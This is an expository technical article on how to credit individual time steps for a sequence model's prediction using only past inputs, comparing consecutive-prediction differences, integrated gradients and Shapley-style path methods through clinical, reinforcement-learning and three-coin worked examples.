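# Attributing Sequence Model Predictions to Time Steps Using Only Past Inputs

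## What it means to credit a time step using only the past

A sequence model is a machine-learning model that reads its inputs one after another and predicts something from them. It might use the words of a film review to predict the review's sentiment, a hospital patient's blood tests to predict the patient's risk of dying in hospital, or the moves of a program playing a video game to predict the final score. Each position in the sequence is a time step. Attribution divides a prediction among the inputs by giving each one a number, called its credit or contribution, for how much it added to or subtracted from the prediction.

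Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave a formal definition that carries over to sequences directly. Take a model F, an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and a second input x′, the baseline. An attribution is a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to F(x) relative to x′. The baseline is there because blame needs a comparison: people who blame an event for an outcome have in mind, usually without stating it, what would have happened in its absence. For a photograph the baseline might be a black image, and for a text a string of zero vectors in place of the words. Sundararajan and colleagues also wanted the credits to add up,

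a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = F(x) − F(x′),

a property that goes by the name of completeness. It matters wherever people use the prediction as a quantity. Their example is a model that estimates insurance premiums, where incomplete credits would leave part of the price unexplained.

The choice of baseline is less obvious for sequences. One option is all zeros, but Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts*, prefer the last known values. Suppose a patient's hourly temperature readings, starting at noon, are 99, 100.1, 100.2 and 100.9°F, and we want to know what has changed since 1:30. Their baseline keeps the first two readings and repeats 100.1 for the other two. The credits then describe how the patient has changed from the last values known at 1:30, rather than how the patient differs from an all-zero record.

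(A credit describes the prediction, which is not the same as describing the illness. Hardt and colleagues came across a lung volume of 500 ml, a normal value, that went with high predicted risk. Only patients on a ventilator have the measurement at all, and doctors more often fix the volume at 500 ml in serious cases. A large credit for that reading would be a fair account of the model and a poor account of the lungs.)

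### Predicting from a prefix

A prefix is the part of a sequence that has arrived by step t, x₁ to xₜ. A prefix predictor is a model that uses only the prefix at each step to forecast the final outcome. The hospital model just described is a prefix predictor that outputs a new risk score each time a result comes in.

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, a method for programs that learn from late rewards, state what an ideal prefix predictor would output. If y is the outcome at the end of the sequence, and training drives the model towards the average outcome for each prefix, then a perfect one satisfies

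F(x₁, …, xₜ) = E[y | x₁, …, xₜ],

the expected outcome given everything so far. Before any input arrives, the output is E[y], the plain average over all sequences. That gives a second candidate for the reference value from which to count credits, beside the model's output on a baseline input.

Two common designs can produce such running forecasts. A recurrent network, such as an LSTM, carries a memory forward and updates it at each step. A decoder-only transformer, the design behind GPT-style language models, processes the whole text at once but uses a mask to stop each position from drawing on later ones. Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues (2024) point out in *Progressive Inference* that one pass over n words therefore yields n predictions with almost no extra computation, each based only on the words up to its position.

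A model can produce a prediction after every step, but if it is trained only to be right at the end, nothing in its training ensures that the earlier predictions are good forecasts. Kariyappa and colleagues treat each intermediate prediction as an approximation to what the model would output with the rest of the text masked, and they warn that the approximation error varies with the position, the length of the input and the model. Arjona-Medina and colleagues are stricter and turn to other ways of assigning credit when they cannot ensure that the model predicts the target at every step.

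### Past-only, prefix-restricted and retrospective credit

Let c(t, s) be the credit of step t in the explanation available at time s, when x₁ to xₛ have arrived (so s is at least t). The finished sequence has length n.

An attribution is *past-only* if c(t, s) depends only on x₁, …, xₜ and has the same value for every s from t to n. The credit for step t is therefore fixed as soon as that step arrives.

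An attribution is *prefix-restricted* if c(t, s) depends on nothing after time s. The credit of step t may still move as s grows.

An attribution is *retrospective* if it uses the whole sequence, so that c(t, n) can depend on xₜ₊₁, …, xₙ as well as on what came before.

Every past-only attribution is prefix-restricted, but the reverse is not true. The difference is easy to miss because a prefix-restricted explanation never uses data from after the moment it is computed. Its credits can still change over time, but this shows only when someone compares the current explanation with one from an hour ago and finds that an old measurement has a new credit. A simple test is to compare two sequences that agree up to step t and differ afterwards. A past-only attribution must give steps 1 to t identical credits in both.

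Both properties appear in the work of Hardt and colleagues. They let an input's weight depend on which rise in risk they want to explain, and expect only that inputs after the end of that rise get zero weight, which is prefix restriction. One of their methods, which credits each step with the change in the score at that step, also keeps the weights it has already assigned fixed as new events come in.

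### Why reading leftwards is not enough

A model that cannot look ahead can still produce explanations that depend on later inputs, as a two-step example shows. The model's memory is the sum of its inputs so far, and its risk score is half the square of that memory. (This is a one-dimensional version of a system that Hardt and colleagues analyse.) The score after the first input is p₁ = ½x₁², whatever comes next, and the score after the second is p₂ = ½(x₁ + x₂)². A crude measure of the first input's credit is the derivative of the final score with respect to that input, which is x₁ + x₂. With x₁ = 1, this credit is 2 if the second input is 1, and 0 if the second input is −1. The model and the first input are the same in both cases, so the difference in the first input's credit comes entirely from the second input.

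This happens because the method explains the final output, which is a function of all the inputs. Where inputs interact, the effect of an early one depends on the later ones. Arjona-Medina and colleagues observe the same problem in integrated gradients, which adds up gradients on the way from the baseline to the input, and in layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output backwards through the network. Both use information from later in the sequence to credit an earlier step.

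Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *Delta-XAI*, a framework for explaining changes in live predictions, put this into an exact identity. Their model reads a sliding window of recent steps and nothing after the present. For any attribution method that is complete, has a fixed baseline and is linear (the credits for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their credits), they prove that the change in the prediction between two times has three parts:

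change = credits of the newly arrived steps
+ revisions to the credits of steps in both windows
− old credits of the steps that have dropped out.

They call the middle part the "delayed effect". It is how much the method's attributions to already observed measurements have changed. For a past-only attribution, it would be zero at every step.

The revisions can be large. Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, built a model that forecasts circulatory failure from 231 clinical features at five-minute intervals, masked so that it can't use later steps. They then ran 14 explanation methods on the records of two patients. The methods based on gradients, Shapley values (an input's average effect over all orders of adding the inputs) or removing inputs gave sharply different credit maps for two neighbouring time steps,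 although the patient was in circulatory failure at both. The gradient-based maps also put most of the credit on the current step and very little on earlier ones, so a reading could presumably get most of the credit when it arrives and almost none five minutes later. Two patients are a small sample, and a shifting map isn't wrong in itself if the aim is to explain the latest prediction. But such maps can't serve as a lasting record of what each measurement did.

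Yadav and Subbian report a worse fault in the methods that remove or shuffle inputs, where observations after time T influenced the map for time T. This violates even prefix restriction. The mask keeps later data out of the prediction at T, so the leak must come from the explanation procedure.

### What a step changed, and what part it played

Whether any of this is a defect depends on whether the person wants to know what a step changed when it arrived or what part it played in the final result. The two answers can differ and both be correct. A blunder that someone repairs ten steps later may have made the forecast much worse at the time but contributed nothing to the final result. An unremarkable early choice may barely change the forecast but turn out to have decided the result.

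A clinician watching a live score needs to know what changed. Kim and colleagues give the example of a 50% sepsis probability, which means the patient is improving if it fell from 90% but may mean severe deterioration if it rose from 10%. An explanation of the level alone would miss this difference. Hardt and colleagues add that many hospital patients are at high risk all the time, so repeated alarms about the level wear staff out, and that dozens or hundreds of new events may have accumulated since the doctor last saw the patient. They want explanations to concentrate on those new events. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaSHAP*, narrow the focus further, to the measurements at the newest time step. These get signed credits that sum to the difference between the prediction with them and the prediction without them. Rajkumar, Amure and colleagues (2026), in *AdaptiveDeltaXAI*, describe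 a similar need outside medicine. An on-call data centre engineer sees an anomaly score of 0.80, which could indicate a fault that is getting worse, a stable fault already under investigation, or a system that is recovering.

A similar problem arises in reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trial and reward. Often the only reward comes at the end of an episode, long after the actions that led to it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues spread that final reward back over the steps. If an action's share depended on what happened afterwards, the same action in the same situation would receive different amounts from one episode to the next, and the learner would have to average out the noise. They therefore prefer differences between consecutive predictions to methods that use later inputs. They prove that redistributing the reward doesn't change the best course of action, so a noisier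 division only slows learning.

Someone auditing a finished case wants to know what part each step played, which requires information from later steps. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, studied failed runs of systems in which several language models work together. They call a mistake decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps adjust, would turn the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, they blame the earliest. Nobody can apply this definition at the moment of the mistake, because it depends on how the run ends. One of the automated judges they tried reads the log step by step and stops at the first mistake it finds, which may well be harmless. Another reads the complete log. The task is hard even with the complete log. Three human experts spent between 23 and 31 hours each on 184 failures, and marked 15% to 30% of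 their own judgements as uncertain.

Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, drop the requirement that one correction would have saved the run, since failures often come from several errors together. They attribute the failure to a step if it is erroneous given the task and the steps before it, no later step corrects the error, and the error contributes to the failure. Only the first condition can be checked using the past alone. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the step where the failure becomes observable may be a late consequence of an earlier error, so an auditor can't just look at where the run visibly went wrong.

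### Three coins

A small example makes it possible to compare methods number by number. Toss three independent fair coins in order, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each worth 0 or 1, and let the outcome be

y = 2·x₁·x₃ + x₂.

| x₁, x₂ | y if x₃ = 0 | y if x₃ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 3 |

The second coin adds its own value regardless of the others. The first and third contribute 2 jointly but nothing separately, so it is unclear how to divide the 2 between them. The coins are independent, which avoids the further complication of one input carrying information about another, as one blood test does about the next.

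The model's output averages 1 over the eight outcomes, so a perfect prefix predictor outputs 1 before the first toss. An all-zeros baseline input gives an output of 0. The total credit to divide among the time steps depends on which of these two values is used as the reference.

The sequences (1, 1, 1), with y = 3, and (1, 1, 0), with y = 1, differ only in the last toss, so a past-only method must give step 1 the same credit in both, and likewise step 2. If the method is also complete and uses the same reference value for both sequences, the credit for step 3 must differ by 2 between them, the full difference in y.

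An auditor could reasonably object that step 1 deserves more credit in (1, 1, 1) than in (1, 1, 0). Changing x₁ to 0 would reduce y from 3 to 1 in the first sequence but leave it at 1 in the second. A past-only method cannot give step 1 more credit in the first sequence, because the two sequences are still the same when the first coin lands.

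## Differences between consecutive predictions

In the coin example, a complete past-only method has to give the third toss 2 more credit in (1, 1, 1) than in (1, 1, 0). The simplest method that does so credits each step with the amount by which the forecast moved when the step arrived. Arjona-Medina and colleagues define it for a prefix predictor F as

h₀ = F(empty prefix)

hₜ = F(x₁, …, xₜ) − F(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) for t ≥ 1.

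Here hₜ is the credit assigned to step t, and h₀ is the forecast before any input, a constant not credited to any step. Both predictions in the formula for hₜ are available as soon as step t arrives, so the credit depends only on inputs up to step t. If the model already outputs a prediction after every step, computing the credit takes one subtraction, without gradients or reruns.

When we add the credits, each intermediate prediction appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. For three steps,

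h₁ + h₂ + h₃ = [F(x₁) − h₀] + [F(x₁, x₂) − F(x₁)] + [F(x₁, x₂, x₃) − F(x₁, x₂)] = F(x₁, x₂, x₃) − h₀.

Because this sum telescopes, the method is complete for any F, good or bad, with h₀ as the reference value. Completeness also holds at every prefix, so the credits up to hour 10 of a hospital stay account exactly for the score at hour 10.

If we set the constant h₀ to 0, the first step's credit includes the average outcome as well as the step's own effect. Arjona-Medina and colleagues give the first step the whole first prediction in their reinforcement-learning version. For the coins (1, 1, 1), the first toss would then get a credit of 1.5 and the second 0.5, although both tosses changed the forecast by the same amount.

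If the outcome is success or failure, coded as 1 or 0, then F is the predicted probability of success and each credit is a change in that probability. A step that raises the forecast from 0.30 to 0.45 gets a credit of 0.15.

### What an ideal predictor guarantees

Telescoping doesn't make the credits meaningful. That depends on F, and so on how F learned. Suppose training penalises the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome y. For a given prefix, let m be the average outcome over all sequences that begin with it. A predictor that outputs g has the mean squared error

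E[(y − g)² | prefix] = Var(y | prefix) + (m − g)².

No choice of g affects the variance term, and the other term is zero only when g = m. The best prediction is therefore m, the output of the perfect prefix predictor. Gasbarra, in *Some Basic Facts from Martingale Theory*, a set of lecture notes, gives the general statement: among all quantities that one can compute from the available information, the conditional expectation has the smallest mean squared error. For such a predictor,

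hₜ = E[y | x₁, …, xₜ] − E[y | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁],

the change in the expected final outcome. Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe it as the information gained at step t for predicting the target.

These differences are well known in probability theory, and Raginsky and Sason (2015) use them in *Concentration of Measure Inequalities and Their Communication and Information-Theoretic Applications* under the name "Doob martingale decomposition". A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its current value, such as a gambler's fortune in a fair game. *Even more on martingales*, a set of MIT lecture slides by Sheffield, states that the successive expectations of one quantity always form a martingale as information accumulates. This holds even if the inputs are not independent.

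It follows that every credit has mean zero given the past:

E[hₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁] = 0.

If the first nine steps showed that the tenth would probably raise the forecast, an ideal forecast would already have risen. Each credit therefore compares the input that arrived with the average of the inputs that might have arrived, rather than with an all-zeros baseline. A first coin that lands on 0 gets a credit of −0.5 because it could have landed on 1. An event that was certain to happen gets zero credit, however harmful it is.

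The credits of different steps are also uncorrelated. Take an earlier step s and a later step t. The value of hₛ is known before step t arrives, so

E[hₛhₜ] = E[hₛ · E[hₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁]] = E[hₛ · 0] = 0.

Now square the sum of all credits and average over sequences. The cross terms vanish, which leaves

Var(F(x₁, …, xₙ)) = E[h₁²] + E[h₂²] + … + E[hₙ²].

The left side is the part of the variance of y that the inputs explain, which is all of it if they fully determine the outcome. The rest of the variance is the mean squared error of the last prediction. The mean squared credits therefore divide the explained variance exactly among the time steps, and each one measures how much its position matters over a whole population of sequences.

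For the coins, the ideal forecast is 1 before the first toss, x₁ + ½ after the first toss, x₁ + x₂ after the second, and y after the third.

| x₁, x₂, x₃ | Predictions | Credits of steps 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 3.0 | 0.5, 0.5, 1.0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 1.0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1.0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1.0, 0.5, 1.0, 1.0 | −0.5, 0.5, 0.0 |

In general h₁ = x₁ − ½, h₂ = x₂ − ½ and h₃ = x₁(2x₃ − 1). The first two credits are always ½ in size, so their mean squares are 0.25 each. The third is 1 in size when x₁ = 1 and zero otherwise, which gives a mean square of 0.5. The total is 1.0, the variance of y over the eight outcomes. (Uncorrelated doesn't mean independent: the first coin tells us how large the third credit will be, but not its sign.)

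Even an ideal forecast can change a lot. Sheffield asks how many candidates in a primary election should be expected to rise above 20% at some time in a prediction market whose prices are continuous martingales. Suppose they all start below 20%. A candidate who starts at probability p either reaches 0.2 or falls to 0, and since the expected price must stay at p, the chance of reaching 0.2 is p/0.2. The starting probabilities sum to 1, so the expected number is 1/0.2 = 5. Only one candidate wins, so on average four others gain substantial positive credits that later news cancels, and neither the credits nor the cancellations are mistakes.

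Steady drift is much more suspicious. Raginsky and Sason give the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which says that if step k can move a martingale by at most dₖ, the chance that it ends at least a distance u from its start is at most 2·exp(−u²/(2Σdₖ²)). For example, an ideal risk score that moves by at most 0.01 at each of 100 steps would end 0.3 or more from its starting value in at most about 2% of cases. If a real score does this more often, it is reacting too slowly, and some steps are getting credit for information that arrived earlier.

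### The linear case

For linear models, Arjona-Medina and colleagues work out how much an additional input improves the prediction on average. They measure this by R², the share of the outcome's variance that the model explains. Let x stand for the inputs so far and z for the new one. Then

gain in R² = (mean squared error without z − mean squared error with z) / variance of y.

(Equation A370 of their paper has the two errors the wrong way round, which would make the gain negative. The results that follow it have the correct sign.) A theorem from Rencher and Schaalje's textbook on linear models turns the gain into correlations:

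gain in R² = (r̂ − r)² / (1 − R²_zx).

Here r is the correlation between z and the outcome, r̂ is the value of r expected from the relation of z to x, and R²_zx is the share of z's variance that x explains. Arjona-Medina and colleagues reduce the right-hand side to the squared correlation between the outcome and the error in predicting z from x. A new input adds to R² only through the part that the earlier inputs could not predict.

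Suppose x is a single input that has a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome, and z has a correlation of 0.5 with both the outcome and x. Then r̂ = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the gain from z is 0.04/0.75, or about 0.05. If z had arrived first, it would have explained 0.25, leaving a gain of about 0.16 for x. The total is 0.41 in either order, but z's share is nearly five times as large when it comes first.

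The gain can also exceed what z would explain alone. If z has no correlation with the outcome and the other numbers stay the same, the gain is 0.09/0.75 = 0.12. This could happen if z were a second sensor that records only the background noise in the first. Its reading is useless alone, but the model can use it to remove that noise from the earlier reading.

A linear regression on the three coins explains 0.75 of the variance, 0.25 from each coin. The remaining 0.25 comes from the product x₁x₃, which no linear model can represent. The ideal prefix predictor captures this product, which adds the full 0.25 to the third coin's share, raising it from 0.25 to 0.5.

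### Training a predictor for every prefix

These guarantees require good forecasts at every step, which the usual way of training a sequence classifier doesn't provide. In *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency*, Maystre, Barello and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model (125 million parameters) on four text-classification datasets. One version of the training loss counted only the prediction at the last token (a word or piece of a word). Another compared the prediction after every token with the final label. The table shows percentage accuracy after 4 tokens, after 16 tokens and on the full text for medical abstracts (OHSUMED) and news stories (AG-NEWS).

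| Training loss | OHSUMED: 4 / 16 / all | AG-NEWS: 4 / 16 / all |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 16.7 / 45.0 / 80.6 | 54.4 / 78.3 / 94.8 |
| Every token, final label | 30.5 / 65.5 / 81.1 | 80.0 / 92.6 / 94.8 |
| Every token, temporal consistency | 33.7 / 68.3 / 81.8 | 81.4 / 93.0 / 95.0 |

Guessing the most common class is right 16.0% of the time on the medical abstracts, and after four tokens the model trained only on its prediction at the last token does hardly better than that. Yet it closely matches the other models on full texts. Its high final accuracy doesn't make it a sound basis for credits, because the changes in its early predictions would be largely meaningless, and later words would get credit for information that earlier words had already supplied. Training on every prefix reduces final accuracy little or not at all. In most of the short-prefix comparisons, a model trained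 this way also beat separate models trained for each prefix length.

However, the final label is a noisy target for an early prediction. The first four words of a review, for example, can precede either praise or complaint. The temporal-consistency loss in the table's last row addresses this. For an ideal predictor, each prediction equals the average of the possible next predictions, which is equivalent to the credits having mean zero. Maystre and colleagues therefore train each prediction towards the model's own later predictions, and only the last prediction entirely towards the label. A setting λ determines how far ahead the targets lie, and λ = 1 gives the plain loss on the final label.

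They analyse the benefit in an artificial process. A sequence moves at random through several layers of W states each and then ends in 0 or 1 with equal probability. The correct forecast is ½ in every state, so the correct credit is zero at every step before the outcome. If the forecast for each state is the fraction of sequences passing through it that end in 1, then with 20 sequences per state the standard error is about 0.11. Neighbouring forecasts typically differ by about 0.16, all of it false credit. If the estimate for each state instead uses the estimates for the states that follow it, sequences that pass through the same state share information. With enough data, the expected squared error in the first layer becomes W times smaller.

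The gains were more modest on the real texts, though on the medical abstracts a model trained with the plain loss had to be about ten times larger to match one trained with the consistency loss. Successive predictions also differed less with the consistency loss. Smaller differences should reduce false credit, but Maystre and colleagues measured accuracy and stability, not attributions, and a smoother forecast could also react too weakly to an important word. Their largest model had 1.3 billion parameters, so the size of the benefit in much larger models is unknown.

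The idea of learning from successive predictions goes back to Richard Sutton's 1988 paper on temporal-difference learning. Maystre and colleagues quote Sutton on assigning credit by "the difference between temporally successive predictions". In temporal-difference learning, a training algorithm uses this difference to adjust the model, whereas here the difference is the explanation.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues combine several losses to train their predictor of game scores. The squared error of the last prediction has full weight, while the average squared error over all steps has a weight of one tenth. Another loss, also weighted one tenth, trains the model to predict at each step what its own forecast will be ten steps later. These additional losses encourage the network to store an important event when it first occurs, even if later inputs repeat the information. Without them, the final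 forecast could be just as good, but a later step would get the credit.

### When prediction errors become credit

Any error in F carries over to the credits. Suppose a coin predictor is 0.2 too high after the first toss and 0.2 too low after the second. For (1, 1, 1) it outputs 1.0, 1.7, 1.8 and 3.0, so the credits are 0.7, 0.1 and 1.2. The first coin appears seven times as important as the second, although they contributed equally.

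Errors that persist distort the credits less. If the predictor is 0.3 too high from the start until just before the last toss, its outputs are 1.3, 1.8, 2.3 and 3.0, and the first two credits are still 0.5 each. But the credits must add up to the change from the first prediction to the last, which is now 1.7 instead of 2.0. The third toss gets 0.7 instead of 1.0 because the error ends at that step.

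If the errors of two neighbouring predictions each have standard deviation σ and their correlation is ρ, the variance of the false credit is 2σ²(1 − ρ). With σ = 0.1, the standard deviation of the false credit is 0.14 if the errors are uncorrelated and 0.03 if their correlation is 0.95.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues prefer an LSTM, whose gates control what enters and leaves its memory, to a feedforward network, which has no memory and must compute each prediction from the current state alone. They expect the errors in consecutive LSTM predictions to be highly correlated, and so mostly to cancel in the difference, because both predictions come from nearly the same memory contents. The LSTM can also reuse what it has stored, which should make its errors smaller. Its prediction changes mainly when it stores something new, so an uneventful step gets no credit by default. For Atari games, they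 strengthen this default by starting the input gates almost closed and omitting the forget and output gates.

Their results partly support the argument. On one of their artificial tasks, the credits became good enough to solve the task while the LSTM's early forecasts were still too inaccurate to use directly as estimates of the final outcome. The LSTM had stored the key events in its memory because its late forecasts depended on them. But the cancellation isn't complete. The failures they list include the Atari game Hero, where false credits disturbed learning and the final score was 15,068, compared with 32,383 for the same learning algorithm without these credits.

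The problem is worse in long sequences for anyone who ranks steps by the size of their credits. If 1,000 steps contain no information and the prediction errors are independent with standard deviation 0.05, the signed credits add up to nearly zero because the sum telescopes, but their absolute values add up to about 56.

The variance formula offers a partial check. For an ideal predictor, the mean squared credits sum to the variance of the final prediction, so a clearly larger sum on held-out data is a sign of false movement. If independent errors of standard deviation 0.2 affect the coin forecasts after the first and second tosses, the sum is 1.16 instead of 1.0. But a faulty predictor can also pass the check. One that outputs 1 until the last toss and then the true outcome has mean squared credits of 0, 0 and 1, which also sum to 1.0, yet it gives the third coin all of the credit in every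 sequence. Catching this fault requires checking the accuracy of the early predictions.

### Whose prediction the credits explain

If the model outputs a forecast after every step, as a live hospital risk score does, the differences between consecutive forecasts describe that model. Many models produce only one output, after reading the whole sequence. For these models, an analyst can train a separate predictor to forecast the output from each prefix of the sequence, but the credits will explain the new predictor, not the original model.

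Even a perfect new predictor can produce credits that badly misrepresent the original model. Suppose a patient has the same blood test in the morning and in the evening, each result is normal or abnormal with equal probability, and the two agree nine times out of ten. The original model does not use the morning test and outputs 1 if the evening test is abnormal and 0 otherwise. An ideal prefix predictor of that output starts at 0.5, moves to 0.9 after an abnormal morning result and reaches 1.0 if the evening result is abnormal too. The morning test therefore gets a credit of 0.4 and the evening test 0.1. These credits correctly describe when the output became predictable, but they give most of the credit to the morning test, even though altering its result would not change the original model's output.

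A predictor trained on real outcomes instead of the model's outputs matches the model less closely. Its final value may differ from the model's, and then the credits don't add up to the prediction being explained.

One way round the second model is to take differences inside the original. *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks* (2017) does this for LSTMs that classify text. The network's output for a class depends on its memory cells c at the final step T, through the output gate o_T and a row of weights W. The credit of word j is

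exp(W(o_T ⊙ (tanh(cⱼ) − tanh(cⱼ₋₁)))),

where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. These credits multiply together to give the unnormalised score of the class, in the same way that ordinary differences add up. The memory exists at every step, so there is nothing further to train. But the output gate comes from the end of the text, so a word's credit isn't final until the last word has arrived.

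The method also produced many false positives, words that wrongly received high credit. The paper traces them to the forget gates, which control how much of the old memory is kept at each step. Suppose the second word raises a cell from 0 to 1 and the fifth word resets it to 0. Differences in the cell's value give 1 to the second word and −1 to the fifth. These differences correctly record how each word changed the cell when it arrived, but the second word had no influence on the final output. The paper's remedy is to scale each word's contribution to the cell by all later forget gates, which removes the false credit and makes the method fully retrospective.

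### Redundant, joint and revealing inputs

Some divisions of credit look wrong even when F is ideal and is the model under study. The arithmetic is correct in these cases, but the credit depends on when information arrived, and readers may expect it to depend on something else.

When two inputs carry the same information, differences between consecutive predictions give all the credit to whichever arrives first. For example, if a laboratory sends the same result twice, and that result decides an outcome that had even odds beforehand, the prediction goes from 0.5 to 1.0 after the first copy and stays there. The first copy gets a credit of 0.5 and the second gets none. Setting one input to zero at a time does no better when either copy is enough for the model. As Arjona-Medina and colleagues point out, removing either copy leaves the output unchanged, so neither gets any credit. Differences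 between predictions at least show that the information mattered, though not that the second copy would have served equally well.

When inputs matter only in combination, later inputs get more of the credit. Suppose the outcome is 1 if exactly one of two fair coins lands on 1. The forecast stays at 0.5 after the first toss, and the second toss determines the outcome. The first coin therefore gets zero credit in every sequence, although reversing it would always reverse the outcome. If the outcome is instead 1 only when both coins land on 1, and they do, the forecast rises from 0.25 to 0.5 after the first toss and to 1.0 after the second, so the credits are 0.25 and 0.5.

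The imbalance grows with the number of conditions. Suppose success requires ten fair coins all to land on 1. When they do, each toss doubles the probability of success, so the last toss gets a credit of 0.5 and the first gets about 0.001. If credit were the change in the logarithm of the probability, every toss would get the same amount. This seems fairer here, but the logarithm of an ideal forecast isn't a martingale, so the variance formula no longer applies, and a failure would produce an infinite negative credit. The Shapley value would also give the ten tosses equal credit, but it would use inputs that had not yet arrived.

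The most misleading case is a step that only reveals the outcome. After a student sits an exam, the forecast of a pass is 0.6. A week later, a letter arrives with the result, and the forecast rises to 1.0. The method attributes 0.4 to the letter, possibly more than to any hour of study, though the letter had no effect on the grade. An order for end-of-life care in a hospital record could be a similar case. The forecast of death rises sharply when the order appears because the order reflects what the doctors have already concluded.

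The predictions alone can't show whether a step determines the outcome or only reveals it. If someone tosses the third coin before the other two, hides it under a cup, and lifts the cup at step 3, the prefix predictor receives the same sequences with the same frequencies as before. It therefore makes the same forecasts, and lifting the cup gets the credit of 1.0 or −1.0 that the toss got. Intervening at step 3 could change the outcome in the original game, but with the cup, the intervention would have to come before step 1. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing how the data were generated or running an experiment that changes the step and observes what follows.

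## Integrated gradients, Shapley values and the order in which inputs are added

Integrated gradients and Shapley values, two of the most common attribution methods, work directly on the model's final output and, unlike prediction differences, don't need a forecast after every step. Both start from a baseline, add the actual inputs, and credit each input with the changes in the output that adding it causes. They differ in the order in which they add the inputs. If the inputs are added in the order they arrived, the credits are past-only, and with one further choice they equal the prediction differences.

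### Adding up gradients along a straight line

An obvious measure of an input's effect, the derivative of the output with respect to that input multiplied by the input's value, can be zero even when the input has changed the output. Sundararajan and colleagues show this using a network with a single input, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so the input gets no credit, although nothing else could have raised the output.

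Integrated gradients (IG) avoids the problem by collecting derivatives all the way from the baseline x′ to the input x. The points on the way are x′ + α(x − x′), with α running from 0 to 1, and the credit of input i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In the one-input example with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the credit is 2 × ½ = 1.

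Completeness follows from looking at the output as a function of α alone. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)). By the chain rule, g′(α) is the sum over all inputs of (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∂F/∂xᵢ at that point of the path. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

F(x) − F(x′) = g(1) − g(0) = IG₁ + IG₂ + … + IGₙ.

In practice, a program approximates the integral with an average over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for an LSTM translation system because it is highly nonlinear. If the credits don't add up to F(x) − F(x′), as completeness requires, the program needs more points.

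In the three-coin example, y = 2x₁x₃ + x₂. With a baseline of zeros and the sequence (1, 1, 1), the points on the path are (α, α, α), where the derivatives are 2α, 1 and 2α. Integrating each derivative from α = 0 to α = 1 gives each coin a credit of 1, so IG splits the joint contribution of the first and third coins equally between them.

(The path runs through half-coins, which nobody can toss. The model y = 2x₁²x₃ + x₂ gives the same output as the original for all eight sequences of tosses, but IG gives its inputs credits of 1.33, 1 and 0.67. The difference comes entirely from how the two formulas behave at inputs that never occur.)

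### Where the later inputs enter

If the last coin lands on 0 instead, the path to (1, 1, 0) consists of the points (α, α, 0). The derivative with respect to the first coin is 2x₃, which is zero along the whole path. The credits are (0, 1, 0), so the first coin loses all its credit because of a toss two steps later.

Integrated gradients (IG) evaluates the derivative for step t at points where every input, including those after t, has moved a fraction α of the way from its baseline to its actual value. Later inputs therefore affect step t's credit whenever they affect the derivative with respect to xₜ, so running IG on a finished sequence gives a retrospective attribution. Rerunning it at each time s, on the prediction available then, gives a prefix-restricted attribution, which uses only the inputs up to s.

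Later inputs have no such effect in a linear model. In *Feature Importance for Time Series Data*, Villani, Lockhart and Magazzeni (2022) studied autoregressive models, which forecast the next value of a series as a weighted sum of recent values. They prove that the Shapley credit of a past value is its weight times its distance from the baseline, regardless of which other inputs are present. IG gives the same result because the derivative is the weight. Villani et al. also add up a value's credits over all the forecasts that use it, to detect influential events. Even this total can be computed as soon as the value arrives, because all the weights are known.

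Arjona-Medina and colleagues try to get an LSTM closer to this simple case. When they use IG, they fix the forget and output gates at 1, because these gates can alter the effect of an input long after it has arrived. The memory then only accumulates, but a tanh function still limits the output, and that is enough to make later inputs matter. Suppose a memory cell adds two inputs and the output is tanh(x₁ + x₂). With a baseline of zeros, IG gives the first input

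tanh(x₁ + x₂) · x₁/(x₁ + x₂).

If x₁ = 1, this credit is 0.76 when the second input is 0 and 0.33 when it is 2. Because the output can't exceed 1, a large second input receives some of the credit for output that the first had already produced.

### Routes from the baseline to the input

The straight line is only one path from x′ to x. Sundararajan and colleagues define a path method for every smooth path along which each input moves from its baseline value to its actual value without reversing direction. An input's credit is the part of the change in F that comes from its own movement. The chain-rule argument works on any of these paths, so all path methods are complete.

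Now take a route on which the inputs move one at a time, in order of arrival. While x₁ moves, everything else stays at the baseline. Then x₂ moves, with x₁ already in place, and so on. Only xₜ changes during leg t, so the integral over that leg is just the difference between its two ends:

credit of step t = F(x₁, …, xₜ, x′ₜ₊₁, …, x′ₙ) − F(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, x′ₜ, …, x′ₙ).

This method needs n + 1 runs of the model and no gradients. The formula contains no input after step t, so the credit depends only on past inputs, provided the baseline values are known in advance. A baseline equal to a patient's average reading over the whole hospital stay would include readings taken after step t.

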